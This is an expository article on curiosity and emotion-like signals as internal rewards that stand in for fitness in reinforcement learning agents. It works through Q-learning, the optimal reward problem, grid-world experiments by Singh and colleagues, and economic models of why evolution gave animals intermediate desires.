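# Curiosity and emotion as internal rewards that stand in for fitness in artificial agents

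## Reward, fitness and the designer's goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical score, the reward. The obvious choice is to reward whatever the designer wants, so a backgammon program gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but animals learn from more immediate signals, such as the taste of food, pain and, in many species, the urge to explore, rather than from a count of their descendants. Some researchers have taken a similar approach with artificial agents, rewarding them for finding new things or for learning, or using signals modelled on emotion as rewards. They hope that these agents will do better at the designer's original task.

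### How a foraging animal learns

A vole leaves its burrow each morning, follows a path to a hedge, and finds a bramble behind it with one ripe berry. In this example, the vole's state at each moment is its location, though a fuller description would include its hunger and any owl overhead. It chooses an action, such as walking on, turning back or eating. Its policy is the rule that links states to actions. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares policies to the stimulus-response rules of older animal psychology. After every action the vole receives a reward, which is a single number, such as 1 for eating the berry and 0 for anything else.

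Most of the vole's rewards are therefore zero. It walks three steps for nothing before it eats, and an agent that cared only about the next reward would have no reason to leave the burrow. So the agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the vole heads straight for the berry, the berry is worth 1 at the bramble, 0.9 at the hedge, 0.81 on the path and 0.729 at the burrow. These four numbers are the value function, which gives the future reward the vole can expect from each state. The vole gets no reward at the hedge, but the hedge has a high value, and a vole that always moves towards higher values will reach the berry.

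The vole has to learn these numbers. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The new state is s′, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. Suppose α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at zero. On the first trip, the vole happens to reach the bramble and eats, and its estimate for eating there rises to 0.5. No other estimate changes, because every earlier step led to a state whose estimates were still zero. On the second trip, the step from hedge to bramble earns no reward but leads to a state now worth 0.5, so the estimate for that step becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Value spreads back one step per trip and reaches the burrow on the fourth trip.

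Each correction depends on a prediction error, the gap between the bracketed quantity and the old estimate. Brains seem to compute something similar. Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013), in *Phasic dopamine as a prediction error of intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcements*, review recordings in which dopamine neurons fire when an unpredicted reward arrives. Once a signal reliably precedes the reward, they fire at the signal instead, and their activity dips if the reward does not come. The match is imperfect, since the neurons also respond to unexpected events that have never accompanied any reward, such as a light switching on.

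Q-learning is model-free, meaning the vole stores how good each action is but not where it leads. A planning agent learns a model of which action leads where and with what reward, and works out values by looking ahead. If a fallen branch blocks the gap in the hedge, a planning vole can note the change once and recompute its route, while a Q-learning vole has to walk up to the branch several times before its estimates reflect the change. But the planner's model may be wrong, and looking far ahead takes a lot of computation. Some agents mix the two methods. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Barto and Chentanez, describes one such agent in a simulated playroom.

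Both kinds of learner also have to explore. A vole that always takes the best route it knows will never find the second bramble on the far side of the field. The usual remedy is to make the agent act at random now and then, which works in a small world but is very slow in a large one.

### A score on a whole life

The mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't settle what the reward should be. As Barto points out, it takes the reward as given and works equally well whatever produces it. A designer therefore needs a separate measure, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues propose a fitness function in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (a 2010 article that shares its title with the playroom paper). The function takes the entire history of an agent's interactions with its environment and returns one number, which might be a real vole's surviving offspring or the berries a robot forager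 brings home in a season. Since agents may face many different environments, the designer averages fitness over the ones they care about.

Fitness and reward are easy to confuse because both are single numbers. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole history, computed at the end of its life, and the agent does not learn from it. The agent learns instead from reward, which it receives at every step. A change in the reward can affect fitness only by changing what the agent learns, and therefore how it behaves and what history the fitness function scores.

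Suppose the vole's fitness is the number of berries it eats over a season. The fitness-based reward, the most direct translation, is one point per berry. A designer could instead give one point per berry plus a tenth of a point for each patch of ground the vole visits for the first time. Both are internal rewards, meaning numbers the agent receives at each step. The second is a proxy because it differs from the fitness-based reward but is meant to lead to high fitness. In a field with one reliable bramble beside the burrow, a vole with the proxy reward will probably waste steps exploring and eat less than one rewarded only for berries. Where brambles die and sprout elsewhere, it may well find the new ones sooner and eat more. Which reward is better therefore depends on the field and on how the vole learns, not on the fitness function alone.

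### Why an animal's rewards come from inside it

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show an agent receiving reward from its environment, which includes the critic, the component that computes the reward. This is misleading for animals, whose environment contains food and predators but no reward values. As Singh, Barto and Chentanez write, "The critic is in an animal's head." Neuroscientists likewise distinguish rewards, which are objects or events such as food, from reward signals, which neurons produce.

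The solution is to split the environment in two. The external environment is the field. The internal environment includes the vole's gut, blood sugar, muscles and memories, the circuits that turn these into a reward signal, and everything else inside its skin except the component that learns from reward. The theory's "agent" is only that learning component. A pat on the head can still reward a dog, but only after the dog's internal environment converts the touch into a reward signal.

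Barto recounts a 1971 experiment that shows how much the conversion of food into reward depends on an animal's internal state. Rats learned to run down an alley for food while hungry. When the experimenter then tested them well fed, they ran more slowly at once, without first having to discover that the food had become less rewarding. The alley and the food were the same, and only the rats' internal state had changed.

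Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue that every reward signal comes from inside the animal, so they reject the idea that eating is rewarded from outside and curiosity from inside. The reward of eating depends on how full the animal is, even though the food is external, and the reward of exploring also depends on what there is to explore. The internal environment still plays a special role in curiosity, because whether something is new depends on what the animal remembers.

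### Hull's drives and Harlow's monkeys

Psychologists make a different distinction, between primary and secondary reward. Primary reward is inborn, so sugar tastes good even to an animal that has never eaten it. Secondary reward is learned, as when the vole comes to like the smell of the hedge because berries have followed it. In reinforcement learning, primary reward corresponds to the reward itself and secondary reward to the value function. Secondary reward fades when the primary reward stops, which psychologists call extinction. With the numbers used above, each visit to a bare bramble would halve the vole's estimate for eating there, and its estimates for the hedge and the path would then fall too.

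In the 1940s Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, based a theory of all motivation on this distinction. Bodily needs create drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and whatever reduces a need strengthens the behaviour that came just before. *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949* states that a neutral signal that keeps accompanying such relief "will itself acquire the power of acting as a reinforcing agent." In his theory, the strength of a learned response is drive multiplied by several other factors, so without any drive there is no response. Drive from lack of food peaks after about 59 hours and then declines as the animal weakens. Everything an animal does should trace back to a bodily need, directly or through learned association. Engineers still use the idea for robots that monitor their fuel and temperature and receive reward for restoring them.

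In experiments published in 1950, Harry Harlow and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle of latches. The monkeys worked at it for hours and learned to open it without error, although they received no food, water or other reward. Harlow proposed a "manipulation drive" and seems to have been the first to use the term "intrinsic motivation". *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), an essay on later experiments by the psychologist Edward Deci, gives the usual definition, that people and animals are intrinsically motivated when they act out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity, and extrinsically motivated when they act for a reward that depends on the act.

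*Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia survey of this research, describes similar results. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach empty compartments they could explore. Monkeys learned to tell yellow from blue when the only reward was a look at what was going on outside, and they would hold open a spring-loaded door for hours a day, day after day, for an interesting view.

The best-known finding is that hungry rats explore before they eat. In *Curiosidad y Exploracion* (the Spanish version of a 1966 article in *Science*), the psychologist Daniel Berlyne (1970) writes that a hungry rat may spend some time investigating something new before eating. Later authors sometimes describe this as a preference for exploring over food, but the delay does not show that curiosity outranks hunger in general. Hunger and curiosity are also not independent. *Stimulation Drives* counts about twenty studies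 of how hunger and thirst affect exploration in rats and calls their results markedly inconsistent, partly because many of them confused exploring with merely moving about. The better-controlled studies suggest that deprived animals explore more. This is compatible with Hull's theory, since a hungry animal has reason to look around. The behavior of the monkeys that worked for hours at the puzzle and the door, with no apparent need, is harder to reconcile with the theory.

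### Why exploration looks inborn

Most psychologists rejected one possible defense of Hull, which is that exploring is a secondary reward. On this view, a young animal comes to like looking around because it finds milk or warmth when it does. Barto sets out two reasons they rejected it.

One problem with the theory is that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have had the many pairings of exploration with relief that it requires. *Stimulation Drives* reports similar behavior in infant monkeys, which handle objects within days of birth and by two or three months will learn simple problems for the chance to handle more.

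The other reason to doubt that curiosity is a learned association with food is extinction. A secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore keeps working as a reward even when no primary reward follows. Interest in any particular object does fade, often within minutes, but a new object immediately renews interest. This general taste for new things persists when a learned association with food should have worn off.

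Exploration is useful because an animal that knows its surroundings forages better and escapes faster. The dispute was about where the motivation to explore comes from, and the evidence favours inheritance over learning within the animal's own life. It is less clear what exactly the animal inherits. *Stimulation Drives* argues that a plain drive for changes in stimulation explains most of the results as well as curiosity does, since mice in a dark cage will press a lever to turn on a light for a moment.

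Berlyne distinguished specific exploration, in which an animal lacks a particular piece of information and finds the uncertainty unpleasant, from diversive exploration, in which it seeks stimulation of any kind. In preliminary experiments with blurred pictures, Berlyne found that people valued a sharp version of the same picture more than a sharp picture of something else, which suggests a wish to know what the blurred picture showed. The reward seemed greatest when the blur was moderate, so that people could make several guesses but couldn't confirm any of them.

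Singh, Lewis and colleagues apply the psychologists' conclusion to artificial agents. They treat intrinsic reward as primary reward, present from the start of the agent's life, and find no sharp boundary between it and extrinsic reward. Activities range from eating, which has a short and fairly certain link to fitness, to play, whose link is long and uncertain. They call a reward extrinsic when the link is close and intrinsic when it is distant.

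A designer who knows how to score an agent's whole life must therefore still decide what to reward at each step, and whether and when that reward should differ from the most direct translation of the score. One view is that agents with limited memory, foresight or learning time reach higher fitness with a well-chosen proxy, so the designer should search a given set of rewards for the one that works best. A second is that good general-purpose rewards can be drawn from emotion, in particular from the appraisals (how new, relevant or controllable an event is) that psychologists think underlie it. A third is that curiosity, in the form of a reward for novelty or for learning, could serve as a signal in almost any environment. A fourth is that agents come to pursue such proxies for their own sake, even where they no longer lead to what the designer wanted. The disagreement is over whether more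 capable agents still benefit from an internal reward, how hard it is to find a good one, and whether one chosen in some environments works in others.

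## The view that a limited agent should learn from a reward other than fitness

Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue that a reward should be judged by the fitness of the agent that learns from it, whether or not the reward resembles fitness. A designer should therefore try many internal rewards on the actual agent and keep the one that works best. Their 2010 article with Jonathan Sorg extended the idea to agents that plan and to worlds that the agent can only partly see.

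The proposal seems to conflict with a rule in the field's standard textbook, which Barto co-wrote: the reward should specify what a robot is to achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for anyone who writes rewards by hand, because agents often learn to collect the reward for an intermediate step and never reach the goal. But they argue that an extensive search, like the one evolution carried out, can find rewards that contain knowledge about how to succeed and that greatly raise fitness.

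### The optimal reward problem

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, calls the designer's task the optimal reward problem. Its solution, r*, is

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

The reward r* is the one in the set R that leads to the highest average fitness. A is the agent, including its learning rule, its memory, how it represents states and how far ahead it plans. Only the reward r changes during the search. P is the probability distribution over environments the agent may face, and e is one environment drawn from P. The expression ⟨A(r), e⟩ stands for the agent living in e and learning from r. The same pairing can produce different histories by chance. The fitness function F scores one such history, h, from the first step to the last.

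The agent must be able to compute every reward in the set R, and R must include the fitness-based reward.

Suppose that seven fields in ten have a reliable bramble and that in the other three the brambles keep moving. A vole rewarded only for berries eats 100 a season in a reliable field and 20 in a shifting one. A vole with an extra reward for visiting new ground eats 90 and 60. Their average harvests are 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 and 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 berries a season, so the proxy, which includes the extra reward, is better. If only one field in ten were shifting, the averages would be 92 and 87, and the designer should reward berries alone. These numbers are invented, but the formula works this way. A designer who cares about a single environment can use it too because, as Sorg points out, a mixture of environments is equivalent to one environment that begins with a coin toss.

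By definition, the optimal reward never gives the agent lower expected fitness than the fitness-based reward, because R, the set from which the optimal reward is chosen, includes the fitness-based reward. The two could still always tie, so it takes experiments to find out whether any proxy does better.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over P. The vole with the proxy eats less in seven fields out of ten, and the guarantee does not cover kinds of field that P leaves out. Researchers estimate the average from a limited number of simulated lives, and the highest of thousands of noisy estimates will be partly due to luck. High fitness means only a high score on F. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for designing rewards with language models, includes a simulated humanoid whose walking and crawling scores turned out to be badly specified.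 Simple scripts scored well by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. Even a perfect search for the optimal reward would have counted such behaviour as success.

Sorg gives an example in which the optimal reward reverses the designer's preferences. An agent on a small grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use a worm as bait to catch a fish, worth 1. Fishing is hard to learn because the agent has to carry the worm across the grid without eating it. If the agent lives for between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it has time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit. The best reward function for a life of this length rewards worms highly and penalises fish. When the agent lives for 26,000 steps or more, the best function rewards fish and penalises worms. An agent whose reward keeps the designer's ranking of fish over worms needs a life of about 40,000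 steps before it does better by fishing.

### One search inside another

To find a good reward, Singh and colleagues pick a candidate, draw an environment at random and put in a new agent that knows nothing. The agent learns from the candidate reward until its life ends, and they score the result with F. They repeat this with more environments, average the scores and move on to the next candidate. The designer, or evolution, thus searches for a reward across many lives, while the agent searches for good behaviour within each life by learning a value function.

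They hypothesize that the two searches pick up different facts. The reward can capture only what is constant across environments, because the agent has the same reward in all of them. The value function captures what is constant within one lifetime but may differ in the next.

An experiment with hunger and thirst illustrates the difference between reward and fitness. Food is always available in one corner of a grid and water in another, but the corners change from life to life. The agent gains a point of fitness for each step it isn't hungry, and eating prevents hunger for only one step. Drinking adds no fitness directly, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step.

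Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked when the penalty was about 0.04. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but the agent then spent too little time eating. No reward could specify where the water was, so each agent had to learn this, and it came to walk back and forth between the two corners that held its food and water.

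The division between the two searches is clear partly because the simulation imposes it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) discusses the theory that brains carry out a form of evolutionary selection within a single lifetime. This would make the two searches harder to separate in animals, though the paper maintains that they remain logically distinct.

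The procedure is also slow because testing each candidate reward takes many full agent lifetimes. Later researchers adjust the reward in small steps that seem likely to improve it, as in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, or have a language model write candidates and revise them based on how the trained agents behave.

### The boxes experiment

Thirst is a bodily need, so a reward for drinking is not very surprising. In another experiment, reported in both the 2009 paper and the 2010 article, the search produced a reward for something closer to play.

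The world is a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners, which makes six possible arrangements. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals. The agent uses Q-learning with occasional random moves.

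In one condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes contain food throughout. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so it cannot gain any fitness during that time.

A candidate reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the seven possible combinations of hunger and box positions, and takes no account of where the agent is. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 candidates. For each one they also looked for the best learning rate and the best frequency of random moves, and they report average fitness over 200 sampled environments. These are the winners:

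| Situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
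| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A fitness-based reward depends only on whether the agent has just eaten or is hungry, so its columns contain just two numbers each. The best reward also favours opening boxes. When food is available throughout, a hungry agent gets 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box before it has eaten anything. When food is available only in the second half, all the hungry situations have negative values, but opening a box gives −0.01 while anything else gives −0.05. Adding the same amount to every entry does not change which behaviour is best in the long run, so we can add 0.05 to each. Opening a box then gives 0.04, the other hungry situations give 0, and a meal gives 0.35 or 0.55.

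This small difference determines what the agent does during the 10,000 steps without food. Under the fitness-based reward, every step brings −0.01, so opening a box is no better than walking into a wall. Under the best reward, the agent learns where its boxes are and goes back and forth opening them. When food appears, it eats at a nearly constant rate from the start. Agents with the fitness-based reward only then begin to learn that opening boxes leads to food, so their eating rate rises gradually.

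Agents with the best reward also fed better because they alternated between the two boxes, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Alternating produces more meals because an open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter than that. The reward had to be carefully balanced here too, since some rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but produced fewer meals.

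Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, use the experiment to show what each of the two searches contributes. Opening boxes is necessary in all six arrangements, so it ends up in the reward, while the route to the boxes varies and is left to learning. The world favours this outcome because boxes are the only source of food in every environment the agent might meet. The researchers also chose the closing probability by trial so that alternating would be beneficial. The experiment is good evidence that a search can discover a reward for play where play is useful, but it doesn't show how common such worlds are.

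### The worm experiment

In the boxes world, the agent can see everything that matters and is limited only by time. The 2010 article adds an agent with a permanent limitation. It lives on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors joined at the left. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it is standing on it. Fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

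This agent counts how often each action in each situation has led to each result, treats those frequencies as probabilities, and uses them to work out the best plan at every step. It treats its current observation as a full description of the world, so it cannot represent the fact that it has just looked in the top corridor and found nothing.

With the fitness-based reward, 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise, the agent ate an average of 1.1 worms in its life. To see why, suppose it finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. Its model then predicts that walking to that spot sometimes produces a worm. But the next worm is always somewhere else, and it stays there until the agent eats it. Each time the agent goes back to the top corridor and finds nothing, its estimate of the chance of finding a worm there falls, first to a half, then a third, then a quarter. The estimate never reaches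 zero, and the model predicts no food anywhere else, so the agent keeps returning to the top corridor.

Singh and colleagues searched among rewards with two parts, one for having just eaten and one for doing something the agent hasn't done recently. The best reward they found was

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. With this reward it ate 408.7 worms. An agent that moved entirely at random ate 60.5.

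Eating counts for surprisingly little in these weights. For an agent that has not just eaten, repeating an action it last took 2 steps ago earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.49, while repeating one it last took 10 steps ago earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.89. The difference of 0.40 is more than two and a half times the 0.147 for a meal. Repeating the action it took on the previous step earns it nothing.

An agent that stays at an empty corridor end can vary its behaviour a little by bumping into each of the three walls in turn and then trying to eat. But it will then repeat each action every four steps and earn 0.989 × 3/4 = 0.74 per step, while a tour that repeats nothing for twelve steps earns 0.989 × 11/12 = 0.91. The agent earns more the longer it takes to return to something, so it works its way around the whole grid. Each action also becomes more valuable with every step the agent neglects it.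 Unlike many curiosity rewards, this one therefore doesn't fade as the world becomes familiar, and it needs to persist because there is always another worm to find.

The agent's model is as bad as before and still predicts worms where there are none, but the bonus is large enough to override it. Without the 0.147, the agent would eat only while trying things out.

### How much of the gain comes from exploring at all

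The comparison between 408.7 and 1.1 overstates the proxy's advantage. The planning agent always follows its current plan and acts at random only when two actions tie. The bonus therefore gave one agent a reason to explore that the other did not have, and much of the gap comes from exploring at all. Even the agent that moved at random ate more than fifty times as many worms as the one with the fitness-based reward. A fairer comparison would use a planner with the fitness-based reward that also makes random moves at a well-chosen frequency, but Singh and colleagues did not test one.

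They do argue that the kind of exploration matters. In most applications the designer wants exploration to end as soon as possible, but here it must be systematic and never stop. The random agent never stops exploring, but it wastes most of its moves. By this argument 60.5 is the better benchmark, and the best reward still gives nearly seven times as many worms.

Rough arithmetic supports them. An agent that has found worms in only one corridor needs five moves to reach the end of the next (two left, one up or down, two right), and its plan calls for a different move each time. If it acts at random on one step in ten and chooses among five actions, each move it needs has a probability of 0.02, and the chance of five in a row is about three in a billion. More randomness would get it there sooner but disrupt its later journeys. However, an agent that had already found worms in all three corridors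 might do fairly well, because each failed visit to one end would make the others look better. Without the missing experiment, it is hard to say how much of the gain a tuned rate of random moves would recover.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same agents for 200,000 steps. The agent with the fitness-based reward ate fewer than two worms in that time, so a longer life did not help it. The agent with the best reward ate 0.0745 worms per step, about twelve times the random agent's 0.0060. An agent that could remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal ate 0.1153. The bonus therefore partly made up for the lack of memory, letting the agent eat about two thirds as many worms as the one that could remember.

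The boxes experiment is less open to the objection, because every agent there made random moves at a tuned rate. The fitness-based reward also encouraged exploration through its small penalty for hunger. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that receives −0.01 on every step forever should expect a discounted total of −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. Its estimates start close to 0, so they fall towards −1 for actions it has tried and stay higher for untried ones, which leads it to try those next. Rewards that gave exactly 0 for hunger lacked this incentive to explore and did much worse. The best reward beat a fitness-based reward that already had both sources of exploration, so its remaining advantage must come largely from the behaviour it encouraged.

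Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, later found a similar mixture. They used the same framework to ask why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Their agents, Q-learners with tuned rates of random exploration, received

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the reward from the task, Q is what the agent already expected from the action, ρ is an aspiration level and the weights w are for the search to choose. Agents with the additional terms learned faster and achieved more than agents with r alone in a wide range of environments, especially where rewards were rare or kept moving. Dubey and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to exploration. If ρ is above what the agent usually gets, an ordinary step counts as a loss, and untried actions look better by comparison, much as they do with the penalty for hunger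 in the boxes world. The agents did worse when the aspiration level was too high, and many similar options left them permanently dissatisfied with no gain in performance.

Reward shaping adds reward to guide a learner, and its potential-based form provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. If the only aim were to speed up learning, potential-based shaping would be safer than a proxy. Singh and colleagues think that this guarantee makes it too weak for their purpose. For Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates, whose effect fades with experience. The effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food. The problem is more serious in the worm world. Given the agent's faulty model, returning to the same empty corridor is the best plan under the fitness-based reward, so a bonus that left the best plan unchanged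 would leave the agent stuck.

The argument depends on the agent's limits. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for an agent that lives a long time in an unchanging world, can observe all of it and has a learning method that reaches the best behaviour. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about human desires. Sorg and colleagues later tested the argument by varying how far ahead an agent can plan.

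### Why they see intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a matter of degree

Singh and colleagues infer from these experiments that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards have the same origin and differ only in degree. The search judged rewards only by fitness, without a separate category for curiosity or play, and it produced rewards for eating, drinking, opening boxes and trying neglected actions. They add that even sex is, strictly speaking, only a predictor of evolutionary success, so one could call every primary reward intrinsic.

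The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic reward more sharply. It counts a reward as intrinsic if it depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever they mean to the agent, and as extrinsic if it comes from a fixed function of the environment. The recency bonus in the worm world would probably be intrinsic, because it depends on comparing the present with the agent's past. The reward for opening boxes would be extrinsic, because it is a fixed function of whether the agent is hungry and the state of the boxes. Singh and colleagues, however, regard it as a clear case of intrinsic reward.

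Curiosity often depends on the agent's memory and expectations. One explanation is that an animal's internal workings are among the few things that stay the same wherever it is born, so evolution can build rewards on them.

The two ways of drawing the distinction are compatible, because rewards can differ only by degree in how they serve fitness even if a brain or a program handles them in sharply different ways. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, for example, models people as having separate learning systems for money and novelty, whose estimates are combined only when the person chooses an action. Evolution could have favoured both systems because each contributed to fitness.

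## Why natural selection would reward intermediate goals

Singh and colleagues found their proxies by computer search. Economists have asked what natural selection, a much longer search, would have found. Several have built models to explain why evolution didn't produce an animal that wants only descendants and treats food, sex and exploration as means to that end, which seems the simplest design. In their models, utility, the quantity that an individual's choices maximise, serves as the internal reward.

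Most of these models borrow an analogy from the game theorist Kenneth Binmore. The owner of a firm can't watch everything the manager does, so the owner designs a bonus that makes the manager want to do what is good for the firm. Animals with useful desires leave more descendants, so over many generations their desires should come to resemble those a designer would have chosen, even though natural selection has no intentions. The economists work out the best design and assume that evolution ends up near it.

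### Too few offspring to learn from

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, argues that desires handle new situations better than fixed instructions do. An instruction to visit a particular hedge, for example, is useless to a vole born in another field. In Robson's model, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options without knowing in advance what either tends to yield. If its utility reflects the average rate at which each outcome produces offspring, a simple rule of thumb leads it to the better option without any beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves that any rule that works for all such pairs of options must implicitly use this utility.

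The animal could instead count the offspring that follow from each choice, but it will have very few. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the two probabilities reversed. An animal that doesn't know these probabilities tries each option once and commits to the one that produced more, tossing a coin if they tie. A produces more with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the animal commits to A, the better option, only two times in three.

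An animal born with a liking for A always chooses it and has 5/3 offspring on average. An animal that experiments instead has 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9, leaving out the offspring from the trial. The difference is about 7% per generation, enough to make the first animal's line twice as large as the second's after ten generations.

An inborn liking reflects the experience of many ancestors, far more than one animal could gather. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) compares it to how the chess program Deep Blue scored positions. The program couldn't look ahead to the end of most games, so it looked a few moves ahead and gave points for the pieces left on the board and their arrangement. A programmer could estimate those points from thousands of complete games. A piece, like a meal, is valuable only for what it leads to, but the program can count pieces long before it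 can calculate who will win.

The same argument would apply to exploring, whose effect on the number of descendants is even harder for one animal to observe than the effect of eating.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask how selection could combine information from past generations, such as the value of fatty food, with information only the living animal has, such as where the food is today. They prove that, under certain conditions, the animal makes the best possible choice if its utility is its number of offspring plus a suitable bonus for the action itself. Such an animal sometimes chooses food even when it estimates that another choice would give it more offspring. It still has more offspring on average than if it followed its estimate alone, because the bonus reflects information from past generations that the estimate lacks.

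### Samuelson and Swinkels on imperfect knowledge

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) start with an agent that already wants to reproduce and can estimate its chances of doing so. They ask when it should also enjoy the actions that lead to reproduction.

The agent gets one opportunity, such as food that is dangerous to reach. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability p, where success means living long enough to reproduce. If it refuses, it succeeds with probability q. It sees neither probability, only a signal about each, and it turns signals into estimates with a rule φ. Success has a utility of 1 and failure has 0. The act of accepting, in this case eating, has a utility of y whatever happens afterwards. The agent therefore accepts when

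y + φ(s_p) − φ(s_q) > 0

where s_p and s_q are the two signals. Fitness is simply the chance of success, so y can help only by changing the agent's choices.

If the agent draws the right conclusions from its signals, its choices are already as good as its information allows, so y should be zero and the agent's only goal should be to have descendants.

The argument for other desires depends on one restriction, that the agent must use the same rule φ for every signal. A perfect reasoner would rely on a trustworthy signal and discount a poor one, but this agent can't because it wasn't born knowing which is which. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can easily make animals like carrots a little more or less and keep whichever taste works best, but that building in an understanding of vitamin A and how it affects health and births would be vastly harder. A single animal also couldn't learn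 this by trial and error in time to use it.

In one example, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The probability q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1 that contains no information. The agent should accept whenever p is above 1/3. With y at zero, it instead accepts whenever p is above the random number, and it refuses too often. When the two signals are equal and the agent is undecided, p averages 1/2, which is better than the 1/3 it gets by refusing. A different φ wouldn't help, because any rule that turns higher signals into higher estimates leads to the same choices.

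The best value of y here is 1/3, which raises the agent's success rate from 50% without the taste for food to 52.5% with it. An agent that knew q was always 1/3 would succeed 55.6% of the time without the taste, so the taste makes up for a little under half of what the first agent loses through ignorance. If the informed agent also had a y of 1/3, it would accept every offer and its success rate would fall to 50%, wiping out the gain from knowing q.

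The general result is that y should satisfy

E[p − q | φ(s_p) − φ(s_q) = −y] = 0

The agent should be undecided exactly when accepting and refusing are equally good on average. The right amount of desire depends on the mistakes the agent makes in close cases, and the action's average value can be a poor guide to that amount. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate desire for courtship. People can't hold off blinking for more than a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because we rarely have good information that not blinking would be wise.

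They explain the fear of snakes in a similar way. Suppose each trip into a snake-infested swamp has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. Eating a poisonous mushroom has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being fatal and otherwise makes the eater very ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly, but survivors learn to avoid it. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no such warning and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 trips. An inborn fear is most valuable when people would otherwise learn of the danger too late.

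The best desires may also depend on things that don't affect fitness, such as whether food is in sight. A hunter may know how dangerous today's hunt is but be a poor judge of whether a famine is coming and the meat in hand should be eaten. A strong liking for meat would send the hunter out on days that are too dangerous, while a weak one would leave available meat uneaten. Selection can solve this by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten, which pushes the hunter to eat but not to hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why temptation exists and why people put the cashews away before dinner.

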